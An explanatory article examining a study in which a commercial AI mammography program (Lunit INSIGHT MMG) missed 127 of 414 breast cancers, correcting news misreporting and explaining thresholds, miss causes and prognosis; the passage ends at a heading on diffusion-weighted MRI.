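# The January 2026 report that AI missed 127 of 414 breast cancers

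## What the study did and how it was reported

Artificial-intelligence-based computer-aided diagnosis (AI-CAD) software uses a neural network to mark and score suspicious areas on a medical image. In a study published online in late 2025, one commercial AI-CAD program analysed the mammograms (breast X-rays) of 414 women with confirmed breast cancer, whose mean age was 55.3. The program missed 127 of the cancers, or 30.7%. Two radiologists also read the women's diffusion-weighted imaging (DWI) scans, a type of MRI that needs no injection. Each found about four in five of the cancers that the program had missed.

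The first half of that result became news in January 2026, when EMJ published *AI Misses Nearly One-Third of Breast Cancers, Study Finds* on its website for healthcare professionals. The figure in the headline is correct, but much of what readers concluded from it is wrong. The article also misdescribes which images the software analysed.

### Authors, place and publication

J. Y. Kim, J. J. Kim and seven colleagues published the paper behind the headline in the radiology journal *La Radiologia Medica*. Its title begins *Added value of diffusion-weighted imaging in detecting breast cancer*. All the patients came from a single institution, which EMJ did not name. It was probably Pusan National University Hospital in Busan, South Korea, but this is an inference from the first two authors' initials and the paper's subject. Hall (2026), in *Breast MRI Study Reveals 29 Percent Reduction in Scan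 Time*, describes another study of diffusion-weighted imaging in women recently diagnosed with breast cancer, whose lead author is a Jin Joo Kim of that hospital. Yoon, Kang and colleagues list a Jin You Kim in its radiology department. A commenter who linked to the paper said the data were collected in about 2021, but that comment is the only source for the date.

Two of the study's authors had already raised the question in a conference abstract, *Standalone diffusion-weighted imaging for detecting missed breast cancers* (Kim and Kim, 2025), published in the cancer journal *ESMO Open*. They noted that few studies had examined how AI-CAD misses cancers on mammograms. They aimed to examine the software's misses in women newly diagnosed with breast cancer and to assess how well DWI alone would detect the same cancers.

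The full paper was out by 3 December 2025, when ReachMD, a medical education outlet, published *Enhancing Breast Cancer Detection with Diffusion-Weighted Imaging* (2025). That short article presented the work as an MRI study. It gave the share of missed cancers that the main reader found on DWI but left out the software's 30.7% miss rate. EMJ's article on the same study put the software's misses in the headline and presented the MRI result further down as a "potential solution".

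EMJ's version is the one that spread. A pseudonymous user, Liquidity, posted the link on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title *AI misses nearly one-third of breast cancers, study finds*. By 9 January 2026 the post had 116 points (reader votes) and 60 comments. In early February frontpage, a site that republishes Hacker News, showed it with 153 points. Most of the argument in the thread was about whether AI can do a radiologist's job. One commenter who quoted from the paper objected that the headline missed the point of the study, which was about finding cancers with a different form of imaging and was never meant as a "model shoot-out". That is a fair description, judging by the paper's title and the aims of the earlier abstract.

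### Mammograms, software and MRI

A mammogram is a two-dimensional X-ray image of a breast pressed flat by a machine, so tissues at different depths overlap. Fat looks dark, while tumours look white, as does glandular and fibrous tissue. Dense breasts contain a lot of this white tissue, which can hide a tumour. Having dense breasts is common and is not an illness. The Korean review *유방영상의학에서 인공지능의 진화* ("The evolution of artificial intelligence in breast radiology", 2025) reports that about 70% of Korean women aged 40 to 59 have them.

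Doctors use mammograms for both screening and diagnosis. Screening means taking images of women without symptoms at regular intervals to find cancers early. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* reports that screening reduces breast cancer deaths by 20–35% among European women aged 50 to 69. Nearly all women who attend screening do not have cancer. Diagnosis starts once somebody has found a possible sign of cancer, either on a screening image or as a lump. Radiologists take further images, and if they still suspect cancer, a doctor removes a small sample of tissue for a pathologist to examine under a microscope. The pathologist's finding settles whether the woman has cancer, which an image alone or a program's reading of it cannot do.

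Radiologists have had computer aids for reading mammograms since the 1990s, but the older programs had a reputation for marking too much. A radiologist told RSNA News, a publication of the Radiological Society of North America, that the newer deep-learning programs markedly reduce false positives (alarms over breasts without cancer) and speed up reading. She also warned colleagues to stay alert to the areas that AI tends to miss. The Korean review notes that reading mammograms well takes long training, which is not available everywhere, and this shortage of expertise is part of the appeal of AI-CAD.

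MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) uses a strong magnet and radio waves instead of X-rays. It produces a stack of thin slices, so less overlapping tissue can obscure a tumour. Breast MRI finds more cancers than mammography, but it is slower and more expensive, so mammography remains the standard screening test. For a standard breast MRI, staff inject a contrast agent based on the metal gadolinium, which makes many tumours stand out. Diffusion-weighted imaging (DWI) doesn't need the injection. Lee, Shin and Moon (2021), in *Diffusion-Weighted Magnetic Resonance Imaging of the Breast*, describe it as a rapid technique that measures the motion of water molecules within tissue, which gives information about how densely the cells are packed.

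Two words from the statistics of medical tests are needed to read the headline number. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags. A false negative is a case of disease that the test calls negative. Everyone with the disease ends up on one side or the other, so the sensitivity and the false-negative rate always add up to 100%. In a screening study that the radiology news site AuntMinnie covered in *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection*, for example, the software had a sensitivity of 89.9% and a false-negative rate of 10.1%. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 287 of the 414 cancers were detected, a sensitivity of 69.3%, and the remaining 127 make up the 30.7%. (The women in the two studies were very different, so these figures do not rank the programs.)

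Every patient in the study had cancer, so each result was either a true positive or a false negative, and 127 were false negatives. The study could not produce true negatives (correct all-clears) or false positives (false alarms), because both require women without cancer. The commenter who supplied the 2021 date confused these terms, writing that the study had "zero false negatives" because every patient truly had cancer.

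### The design, in order

The study was retrospective. The researchers selected women whose cancer a pathologist had confirmed and who had had a mammogram and an MRI scan with DWI before surgery, then used those existing images. They did not recruit women at a screening clinic and wait to see who would develop cancer.

The software then analysed the mammograms. According to the methods section, as quoted by a commenter in Liquidity's thread, it was Lunit INSIGHT MMG, version 1.1.7.0, a commercial product built on deep convolutional neural networks. Networks of this type have long been standard for image recognition. For a cancer to count as detected, the program had to score it as suspicious and mark it in the right place. The researchers labelled any cancer that failed either condition "AI-missed".

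Radiologists ordinarily use that label differently. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* defines a missed cancer as one that a radiologist can see, looking back, on an earlier mammogram that somebody had read as negative. The paper cites studies in which about one-third of new breast cancers were visible in this way on prior mammograms. That figure is similar to the one in EMJ's headline, but it is based on human readings from before the diagnosis, while EMJ's is based on software readings of images from women about to have surgery.

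In the last step, two radiologists independently looked at the DWI images alone and used a confidence scale to judge whether each suggested cancer. EMJ's account gives the impression that they saw only the cancers the software had missed, and one Hacker News commenter criticised the study partly on that basis. ReachMD reported that they reviewed both the AI-detected and the AI-missed lesions. That is the better procedure, because radiologists who see only missed cancers know something about every scan before they open it, but every scan still came from a woman with cancer.

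### Corrections to the news wording

EMJ made the plainest error when it wrote that the researchers tested how the AI-CAD system performed "when reading mammograms and breast MRI scans". The software read only mammograms. The paper's title refers to cancers missed by "artificial intelligence-based mammography", Kim and Kim wrote of misses on mammograms, and the "MMG" in the product's name stands for mammography. In Liquidity's thread, a commenter who had developed an AI product for mammography screening pointed out the mistake, but others were already debating how well AI models read MRI. The mistake changes the meaning of the result. If software had missed tumours that radiologists could see on the same MRI scans, the software would clearly be at fault. A miss on a mammogram may also be due to the X-ray, which sometimes does not show the cancer at all.

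The "AI" in the headline was one version of one company's program, so the result can't be generalized to every program on the market or to later versions of the same one. One commenter compared the headline to testing two men who are poor at reading scans and announcing that male radiologists miss a third of breast cancers. If the 2021 date is right, the images were also about four years old when the paper came out. None of this makes the figure wrong for the version the researchers ran, and measuring one such product is useful because hospitals buy them.

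The software missed 127 of the 414 breast cancers in the study, or about three in ten. The study included no women without cancer, so it could not measure how often the software misjudges mammograms among all women screened.

"Missed" here means that the program failed to flag, on a mammogram, a cancer that doctors had established by other means. The women's diagnoses came from a pathologist and did not depend on the program's output, so the program did not misdiagnose anyone in the usual sense. One commenter nevertheless concluded from the headline that "basically AI kills people", and another wrote that where the program had marked the wrong spot it had "misdiagnosed a non-cancer". Whether a miss like this would delay a diagnosis in a clinic depends on who else reads the mammogram and what happens after a negative result, and the researchers tested neither.

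Coverage of the study also misleadingly made the MRI step sound like an upgrade to the software. ReachMD wrote that DWI "meaningfully augments AI-based mammography" and described improved sensitivity when clinics add it to their AI workflow. EMJ more accurately called it a possible "safety net". The software never received the DWI images, and its score stayed at 287 out of 414. Radiologists read those images as a second test, using a different machine, and a second test will usually find some of what the first missed. The study therefore did not compare radiologists and AI directly, since the radiologists' detection rates come from MRI and the software's from X-rays.

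## How the software scores a mammogram and what counted as a miss

The program was almost certainly Lunit INSIGHT MMG, from the Seoul company Lunit. The only direct evidence is the commenter's quotation in Liquidity's thread, but other radiologists have used this product with the same 0 to 100 scale and the same cut-off of 10.

Version 1.1.7.0 was old by the time the paper appeared. Lunit (2019) announced the product's first Korean approval in August of that year. Lunit's current product page dates an internal validation of version 1.1.7.3 to 26 May 2021. If the company numbers its versions in order, 1.1.7.0 was at least four and a half years old at publication. Researchers often work with old versions. A Norwegian team, for example, ran version 1.1.7.2 between September 2022 and April 2023 for *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*.

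### From four X-rays to one score

A standard mammogram consists of four images, two of each breast. The craniocaudal view shows the breast from above, and the mediolateral oblique view shows it from the side at an angle and includes more of the tissue near the armpit.

The program runs each image through a deep convolutional neural network, which detects patterns using filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers (3 by 3, say) that the computer slides across the image. At each position, the computer multiplies each number by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. The sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a bright diagonal edge. Each layer of the network applies many filters, and each layer after the first applies them to the previous layer's results, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated shapes, such as a white mass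 with spikes around it. The computer sets the filters' numbers during training. It compares the network's output with the known answer for each mammogram and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times.

*Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022), by a separate team at Asan Medical Center in Seoul, describes how an earlier version of the program, 1.1.1.0, scored mammograms. The program gives every pixel a suspicion value and displays the values as a coloured heat map. The highest value in an image becomes that image's score, from 0 to 100. The Asan team called this a malignancy score, while the study of 414 women called it an abnormality score. The score is a level of suspicion, so 60 does not mean a 60% chance of cancer. The team counted a case as positive if at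 least one of the four images scored above 10. The program did not use the woman's earlier mammograms, which the Asan radiologists could consult when they had them.

Lunit trained the network on 170,230 mammograms, of which 36,468 came from breast cancer cases and 133,762 from healthy women. Five institutions in South Korea, the United States and the United Kingdom supplied the images, which were taken on machines from three manufacturers. These figures are for version 1.1.1.0, and Lunit may have added images for later versions. A commenter in Liquidity's thread worried that some of the 414 women's mammograms might have been in the training set, which would have made the test meaningless. The Korean training images end in December 2016. If the women's images date from about 2021, as another commenter wrote, an overlap is unlikely unless Lunit retrained the network on newer Korean data.

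The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the product on 17 November 2021 (FDA, 2021). *Lunit INSIGHT MMG* (2021), a clearance summary republished by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that the software, working alone on 2,412 mammograms, had a sensitivity of 85.74% and an AUC of 0.903. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Lunit reports a higher AUC, 0.96, from its internal validation of version 1.1.7.3 on a dataset of 180,000. The two figures come from different images, and an AUC depends heavily on how difficult the cases are.

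### A high score in the wrong place

The researchers treated a score above 10 as suspicious. According to a passage that a commenter quoted from the paper, two cancers scored above 10 but counted as missed because the software marked the wrong place. The other 125 misses must have scored 10 or lower.

Many studies skip the location check and score the whole examination. They count a cancer as detected if the program's score is high, even if the program reacted to harmless tissue in the other breast. Under that looser rule, the software would have missed 125 of the 414 cancers (30.2%) instead of 127 (30.7%), so the location check explains almost none of the reported miss rate.

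Checking the location can matter more when the tumours are hard to see. Kim and colleagues at Asan tested 128 cancers that a radiologist could not see on the mammogram. The program scored 49 of them above 10, but when a radiologist compared its marks with the ultrasound, MRI and pathology findings, only 40 were in the right place. Without the location check, the detection rate would have been 38.3% instead of 31.3%. Of the nine wrong marks, four were on glandular tissue that looked different in the two breasts, two were on an image with a faulty brightness setting and one was on a lymph node to which the cancer had spread. The last two were on normal tissue, and the team could not identify a reason for them.

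A wrong mark can still help in a clinic, because a woman called back for the wrong spot may have further imaging that shows the tumour. But a radiologist may also look at the marked spot, see normal tissue and dismiss the alarm. The stricter rule seems the better test for software meant to point at suspicious areas.

### What the threshold does

The program produces a score, and someone has to decide which scores count as positive. The invented example below shows the effects of that choice.

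| | Scores | Flagged above 5 | Flagged above 10 | Flagged above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five breasts with cancer | 94, 61, 24, 8, 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Five healthy breasts | 35, 14, 7, 3, 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of cancers missed | | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The miss rate triples from the lowest threshold to the highest, even though the software and the images are the same in every column. A lower threshold also flags more healthy breasts, as the second row shows. Catching the cancer that scored 2 would mean flagging four of the five healthy breasts as well. One commenter in Liquidity's thread gave the extreme case, a two-line program that calls every case positive and so detects 100% of cancers.

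The Asan results show the same effect with real scores. At the usual threshold of 10, the program correctly located 31.3% of the cancers that the radiologists could not see. It would have located 39.1% at a threshold of 2 and 15.6% at 53.3. Below 2, the heat map was too faint to tell which area the program had marked.

The cut-off of 10 comes from the program's development, where it gave 90% sensitivity in the tuning dataset, a set of images used to adjust the program before release. The same cut-off does not guarantee 90% sensitivity in other datasets, and in the study of 414 women it gave 69.3%.

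Users can also choose a different threshold. For ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of the program in Stockholm, the researchers wanted software plus one radiologist to flag about as many women as two radiologists would. Lunit says they picked the threshold that gave a ratio of 1.02. Clinical Trials Arena's *Lunit's AI diagnosis tool matches accuracy of radiologists* describes a Danish study of 249,402 screenings in which the software, at one threshold, matched the average sensitivity of the first human reader.

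### A million Norwegian examinations

The largest set of threshold figures for this software comes from BreastScreen Norway, the national screening programme, which invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. Asia Business Daily's *Lunit Announces Research Results on Analysis of 1 Million Mammography Data* (2025) reported that the software found 79.9% of the cancers detected at screening when it "judged the probability of breast cancer as 10% or higher", and 75.5% at 5% or higher. This cannot be right as written, because lowering a probability threshold from 10% to 5% would flag more women and so find at least as many cancers. The figures would make sense if the percentages were shares of examinations, with the researchers ranking all the mammograms by score and calling the top 10%, or only the top 5%, positive.

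A research poster from the same congress uses that method. Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran version 1.1.7.2 on 1,027,430 examinations from 2004 to 2021. Two radiologists had read each examination separately and scored each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). With the top 10% of examinations called positive, the groups in the poster add up to 5,250 of 5,786 screen-detected cancers (91%) and 711 of 1,783 interval cancers (40%). Interval cancers are diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due. The newspaper's 79.9% matches neither figure, but it may come from another of the 15 pieces of research Lunit presented at the congress.

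For stricter thresholds, Bergan and colleagues give figures for some of the groups:

| Cancers, by the radiologists' original scores | Top 10% positive | Top 5% positive | Top 3% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected, both scored 3 or higher (2,623) | 97.9% | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| Screen-detected, one scored 1 and the other 2 (745) | 74.9% | 63.2% | 54.0% |
| Interval, both scored 1 (1,421) | 34.8% | 23.9% | 16.5% |

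The threshold hardly affects the detection of cancers that both radiologists found suspicious. It matters far more for faint cancers. Moving it from the top 10% of scores to the top 3% loses about a fifth of all the faint cancers. A study's miss rate therefore depends on its mix of obvious and faint cancers as well as on the threshold.

Two other Norwegian studies show how the cut-off affects the number of cancers missed. Martiniussen, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Two Deep Learning-based AI Models for Breast Cancer Detection*, tested Lunit's program on 129,434 examinations, including 741 with screen-detected cancers. With a cut-off that called 11.1% of examinations positive, the program found 685 of these cancers and missed 56. With a stricter cut-off that called 3.2% positive, it found 611 and missed 130. Larsen, Olstad and colleagues, in *Performance of an AI System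 for Breast Cancer Detection on Screening Mammograms*, tested a commercial system that found 92.0% of screen-detected cancers when the highest-scoring 10% of examinations were called positive. Calling half of all examinations positive raised this to 99.3%, but the system then also flagged 83% of the examinations that had led to false alarms in the original screening, up from about 32%.

Most of these figures are based on the score for the whole examination, but Martiniussen and colleagues also had radiologists check the location of the marks. Lunit's marks were in the right place for all the screen-detected cancers that both of the study's programs identified, but for only 56 of 68 interval cancers.

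In these studies, the "top 10%" means the top tenth of a ranking of mostly healthy women. It is unrelated to a score above 10. The 414-woman study included no healthy women, so it could not rank women this way.

### Other versions and other programs

The same product can have different miss rates in different studies. Hall's *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis* describes a study of Lunit version 1.1.7.3 in 1,082 women with invasive breast cancer. The software missed 154 of 1,097 cancers, or 14%, less than half the rate in the January report. Some of the difference could come from the newer version, but the patients also differed, and comparing the two studies can't separate these causes.

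Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, running two versions of Transpara, a competing program, on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The older version, 1.7, gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the 737 screen-detected cancers, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The share of all examinations with that score rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, so most of the gain did not come from flagging more women. However, eleven screen-detected cancers lost their top score, and the number of interval cancers with a top score went from 90 to 89 out of 200.

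No such comparison is available for the 414 women. Lunit has updated its product since version 1.1.7.0, and FDA (2026) cleared version 1.1.10 on 23 April, three months after the news report. Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT MMG (v1.1.10)* (2026) lists an AUC of 0.9104 on 2,412 US mammograms, compared with 0.903 at the first clearance. The uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap, so any improvement on this measure is small. An AUC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, so it cannot show how many of the 127 missed cancers the new version would score above 10.

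Another company's program might miss different cancers. RSNA's *Leveraging AI Models to Ease Screening Mammogram Workloads* covers the study by Martiniussen and colleagues, which compared Lunit's program with one that the Norwegian Computing Center trained on 600,000 Norwegian examinations. When each program marked 11.1% of examinations as positive, the two found almost the same share of screen-detected cancers, 92.4% and 93.7%, but each caught some cancers that the other missed.

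## Which cancers the software missed, and why

In the study of 414 women, the software tended to miss small tumours and tumours in dense breasts. According to EMJ, cancers of 2 cm or less were "nearly five times more likely" to be missed than larger ones. EMJ gave no figure for density and no margin of error for either factor. ReachMD named the same two factors as the main predictors of a miss.

The "five times" figure is probably an odds ratio, which the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes produces. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. If, to use invented numbers, the software missed 40 of 100 small tumours and 12 of 100 large ones, the odds of a miss would be 40/60, or 0.67, for the small tumours and 12/88, or 0.14, for the large ones. The odds ratio would be 0.67 divided by 0.14, or about 4.9, but the miss rates,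 40% and 12%, differ by a factor of only 3.3. Journalists often report an odds ratio as "times more likely", which overstates the difference when the event is as common as these misses were. The software may therefore have missed small tumours only about three times as often as large ones.

### How a tumour disappears on an X-ray

Each point on a mammogram shows how much of the X-ray beam the tissue along one line through the breast absorbed in total. Tumours absorb much more than fat but only slightly more than glandular tissue. A 1 cm tumour therefore stands out in a fatty breast, where it takes the place of 1 cm of fat, but hardly changes the total in a dense breast, where it takes the place of 1 cm of glandular tissue. The normal tissue above and below the tumour also shows up as white patches, and a small tumour can look like one of them. Large tumours are easier to see because they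 add more to the total and more of their outline is likely to extend beyond the white tissue around them.

Some tumours are also inherently faint. *Strengths and challenges of the artificial intelligence*, a study of software used to examine dense breasts, counted 254 abnormalities that the program missed. The researchers attributed these misses to small size, a density close to that of fat, or both.

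Digital breast tomosynthesis, or 3D mammography, partly solves the problem by taking X-rays from several angles, which a computer uses to reconstruct the breast in slices. RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* notes that this technique can reveal cancers that other tissue may obscure.

Dense tissue hampers radiologists at least as much as it does software. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* compared the two on 143 cancers that a national registry had recorded within 12 months of a screening mammogram. In extremely dense breasts, the software found 40 cancers and the radiologists found 36.

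### Invisible cancers and overlooked ones

A tumour may be "mammographically occult", meaning that radiologists cannot see it on the mammogram, or it may leave a trace that the reader overlooks or takes for something harmless. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* similarly lists dense tissue and fast tumour growth separately from errors of perception and interpretation.

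According to a table in the paper on the 414 women, quoted by a commenter in Liquidity's thread, two breast radiologists could see 68 of the missed cancers and 285 of the detected ones. The other figures come from subtracting these counts from the published totals.

| | Missed by the software | Detected | Total | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 68 | 285 | 353 | 19.3% |
| Occult | 59 | 2 | 61 | 96.7% |
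| All | 127 | 287 | 414 | 30.7% |

The commenter is the only source for the two counts, but they look plausible. By those counts, 14.7% of all the cancers were occult, which is within the 9% to 30% range that Kim and colleagues at Asan cite from earlier studies.

If the counts are right, the 127 missed cancers fall into two nearly equal groups. Of the 414 cancers, the software missed 14.3% that the radiologists could not see on the mammogram either, and 16.4% that they could. The software can fairly be faulted for the second group. Among visible cancers alone, it still missed 68 of 353, or 19.3%.

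Radiologists would probably have missed some of the 68 as well in an ordinary screening session, with hundreds of healthy women's mammograms to read. According to the same commenter, the radiologists who graded visibility were not blinded, meaning that they knew about the cancers. A faint shadow is much easier to see for someone who knows there is a tumour to find.

Unblinded grading may also explain why the software found only 2 of the 61 occult cancers. The Asan team's software located 40 of 128 such cancers, and *Exploring the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Detection* (2025), another Korean study, reported 6 of 31. Radiologists who know about a cancer tend to count even a slight trace as visible, so the cancers left in the occult group have almost nothing on the image to detect. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the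 patients and software versions also differed.

Timing is another reason a mammogram can look normal. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists look again at the last screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women whose cancers were found between screening rounds. The radiologists still saw no sign of cancer on 82 of them. Some of those tumours may have been tiny or absent at the time of screening. That explanation hardly applies to the 414 women, who had their mammograms shortly before surgery for a cancer that was already there.

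### Misses that radiologists could have acted on

The best account of why this software misses visible cancers comes from the study of invasive cancers that Hall reported, in which the software missed 154 of 1,097. Yee's *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses* describes how a team led by Ok Hee Woo of Korea University Guro Hospital in Seoul investigated the misses. Three radiologists who did not know which cancers the software had missed classified each cancer as "actionable" (suspicious enough on the mammogram to justify further tests) or "under threshold". In a second review, readers who knew which ones it had missed looked for the reasons.

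Of the 154 missed cancers, 95 (61.7%) were actionable. In the study of 414 women, 68 of the 127 missed cancers (53.5%) were visible. "Visible" and "actionable" are different standards, but in both studies radiologists could see more than half of the cancers the software missed.

The team's reasons add up to exactly 95, so they seem to have assigned one to each actionable miss:

| Reason for the miss | Cancers |
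|---|---|
| Overlapping dense tissue | 56 |
| Location outside the usual mammary zone | 22 |
| Architectural distortion | 12 |
| Amorphous microcalcifications | 5 |

Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers* defines the less familiar terms. Architectural distortion means normal tissue looks pulled out of shape, often without a distinct mass. Microcalcifications are tiny specks of calcium, and amorphous ones have no clearly defined shape. Nonmammary zones are areas of the breast outside the typical mammary gland. A network trained mostly on tumours inside the gland may have been given few examples from these zones, though the team did not test this.

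Dense tissue was the most common reason the software missed cancers, even those that radiologists could see. It can cause a miss without hiding a tumour completely, by blurring it enough to bring the software's score below the threshold. One patient, a 42-year-old woman without symptoms, had a 1.1 cm tumour with spiky edges in the upper outer part of her left breast, partly covered by dense tissue. All three radiologists rated it as suspicious, but the software gave it a low score and left it unmarked.

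The miss rate also varied by tumour type. Pathologists group breast cancers by the receptors on or in their cells, which affect growth and treatment. The software missed 17.2% of luminal cancers (those with hormone receptors), 14.5% of triple-negative cancers (those with neither hormone receptors nor excess HER2 protein) and 9% of HER2-enriched cancers. In RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, Sung Eun Song, one of the researchers, suggested that HER2-positive and triple-negative cancers are easier to detect on a mammogram because the former often come with calcifications and the latter tend to have more volume. Hormone-receptor-positive cancers look subtler. They make up about 70% of all breast cancers, so the software had its highest miss rate on the most common type.

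The team included all invasive cancers, from stage 1 upwards, and excluded ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not left the milk duct. Compared with the detected cancers, the missed ones were more often 2 cm or smaller and had spread to the lymph nodes less often. Healthcare in Europe confused "invasive" with "advanced" in its headline, *AI still misses 14% of advanced breast cancer cases, study finds*.

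### Where software and radiologists disagree

Woo's team and the researchers behind the January headline selected women with known cancers. AI-STREAM shows what the same product misses among women attending routine screening, where its sensitivity was 89.9%. Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025) describe AI-STREAM in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* as a prospective cohort study within South Korea's national screening programme, although AuntMinnie calls it a trial. A secondary analysis from October 2025 examined the 148 cancers among 24,543 of the women.

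The software missed 15 of the 148 cancers, and it missed them more often in dense breasts. Radiologists caught 12 of those 15, leaving 3 that neither found, and the software caught 5 that the radiologists had missed. The researchers said one reason the software missed more than the radiologists did is that it does not compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, as radiologists do. A small white patch that was there four years ago is probably harmless, but a new one is suspicious, and the two look alike on a single mammogram.

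In other studies, radiologists missed many more of the cancers that the software missed. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 cancers in women who had already had cancer in the other breast. The software found 59.7% of them on the mammogram, and radiologists had found 53.5% in their original readings. The table compares these results with those of the registry study of 143 cancers and Song's estimate for the Woo study.

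| Study | Cancers | Missed by software | Of these, also missed by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-STREAM, secondary analysis | 148 | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| Woo's team | 1,097 | 154 | about a third |
| *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* | 143 | 47 | 26 (55%) |
| *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer* | 454 | 183 | 145 (79%) |

The figures in the last column vary widely, partly because a cancer that nobody saw on the mammogram is counted only if something else reveals it. Korean women who have had breast cancer commonly get an ultrasound scan with each mammogram, which finds such cancers sooner. Most women in a screening programme get no second test after a normal result, so the 3 cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed in AI-STREAM are probably an undercount.

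*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examines cancers on which the two disagree. The researchers took 1,829 mammography examinations from six European centres, which 39 radiologists had read for earlier studies, and ran Lunit's software on them with the usual cut-off of 10. They identified 26 cancers: 15 that the software missed but at least one radiologist flagged, and 11 that the software flagged but at least one radiologist missed. Fourteen other radiologists then described all 26 without knowing which group each belonged to.

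The cancers the software missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that radiologists missed. They were also harder to see. Radiologists saw no lesion in 29.0% of readings of the software's misses, compared with 15.6% for the radiologists' misses. Calcifications of a typically malignant kind appeared in 13.8% of readings for the software's misses and 28.6% for the radiologists'. The median estimate of the chance of cancer was 15% for the software's misses and 30% for the radiologists'.

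The researchers infer that radiologists and the software make different kinds of mistake. Radiologists seem more often to have overlooked something that was plain once they looked at it, or to have dismissed calcifications as benign. The software's misses look more like errors of judgement, in which it scored the cancers too low, though sometimes close to the cut-off.

Density mattered less here than in the other studies. By the software's density rating, 5 of the 15 cancers it missed were in the two densest of four categories, compared with 8 of the 11 cancers that people missed. The researchers suggest that density may affect software slightly less than it affects people. This is compatible with the result from the 414 women, since density can raise the miss rate of both software and people.

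Twenty-six cases are very few, though, and the groups came from different places. Ten of the 11 cancers that humans missed were from one centre, in Padua. A single radiologist measured the tumours, at the spot where most of the fourteen thought the cancer was. The difference in size is large enough to take seriously, and it agrees with the two larger Korean studies, in which small tumours were harder for the software to detect. The finer differences in shape and margins are too uncertain to support conclusions.

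### Are the missed cancers less dangerous?

Small tumours with little spread are easier to treat, so the software's misses might matter less than their number suggests. Several results support this idea. In the Woo study, the missed cancers had a lower grade on average (their cells looked less abnormal) and lower levels of Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. Among the occult cancers in the Asan study, those the software found had more often spread to the armpit lymph nodes, and the women with those cancers needed more intensive treatment than the women whose cancers it missed. The software's score also seems to help predict later outcomes. EMJ's *AI Predicts Breast Cancer Recurrence Using Preoperative Mammograms* reports that a commercial system's scores predicted recurrence after treatment for ductal carcinoma in situ as well as existing clinical risk models did.

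The most direct evidence is *Long-term prognostic implications of AI-detected versus AI-undetected breast cancers on mammography* (2026). The researchers ran version 1.1.8.2 of Lunit's program on the mammograms of 879 women who had invasive breast cancer in 2013. The software correctly located 83% of the cancers. Among the women whose cancers it detected, 11% later had a recurrence and 7% died, compared with 5% and 1% of those whose cancers it missed.

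The researchers then matched women from the two groups on 29 characteristics of the patient, tumour and treatment, and found no statistically significant difference in recurrence or survival. The hazard ratio for death, which compares the death rates in the two groups, was 4.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 38.1. The data are therefore compatible with a death rate in the undetected group anywhere from half to 38 times that in the detected group. With about 150 undetected cancers in the whole study, a death rate of 1% means one or two deaths, far too few to show that the matched groups fared equally well.

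The unmatched figures are more useful for judging how dangerous the missed cancers were, because matching removes the differences between tumours that make one group of cancers more dangerous than another. On average, the cancers the software missed were less aggressive than the ones it found.

Human readers may well have the same bias. In *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Oberije, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared software with the first human reader on 1,718 screen-detected and 293 interval cancers from three British sites. They found no difference in the invasiveness, grade, lymph node status or size of the cancers each detected. Four of the six researchers worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, which develops such software. In the registry study of 143 cancers, however, 76% of the cancers that the software detected were invasive,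 compared with 69% of those that radiologists detected.

A miss can still do harm. Some missed tumours differed from the average, such as the 42-year-old woman's 1.1 cm tumour, which was grade 3, the highest grade. More importantly, doctors had already found the cancers of all 879 women in the survival study by other means, and the software's later result had no effect on their care. The study therefore shows how women fare when doctors treat a cancer the software would have missed, not when the cancer goes unnoticed until they feel a lump. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women*, a Dutch study of women in a screening programme, found a delay in 26.6% of breast cancer diagnoses. Interval cancers that had been missed at screening had the poorest survival and the highest rate of mastectomy. This is partly because many interval cancers grow fast, so the Dutch figures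 cannot show how much harm the delay itself did.

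## How contrast-free MRI works and what it found

The two radiologists who found most of the cancers the software missed were reading diffusion-weighted imaging (DWI) scans, not mammograms. A mammogram shows how much of an X-ray beam the breast absorbs, while DWI shows how freely water moves inside the breast. A tumour hidden by dense tissue on a mammogram may therefore be easy to see on DWI.

### How moving water becomes a picture

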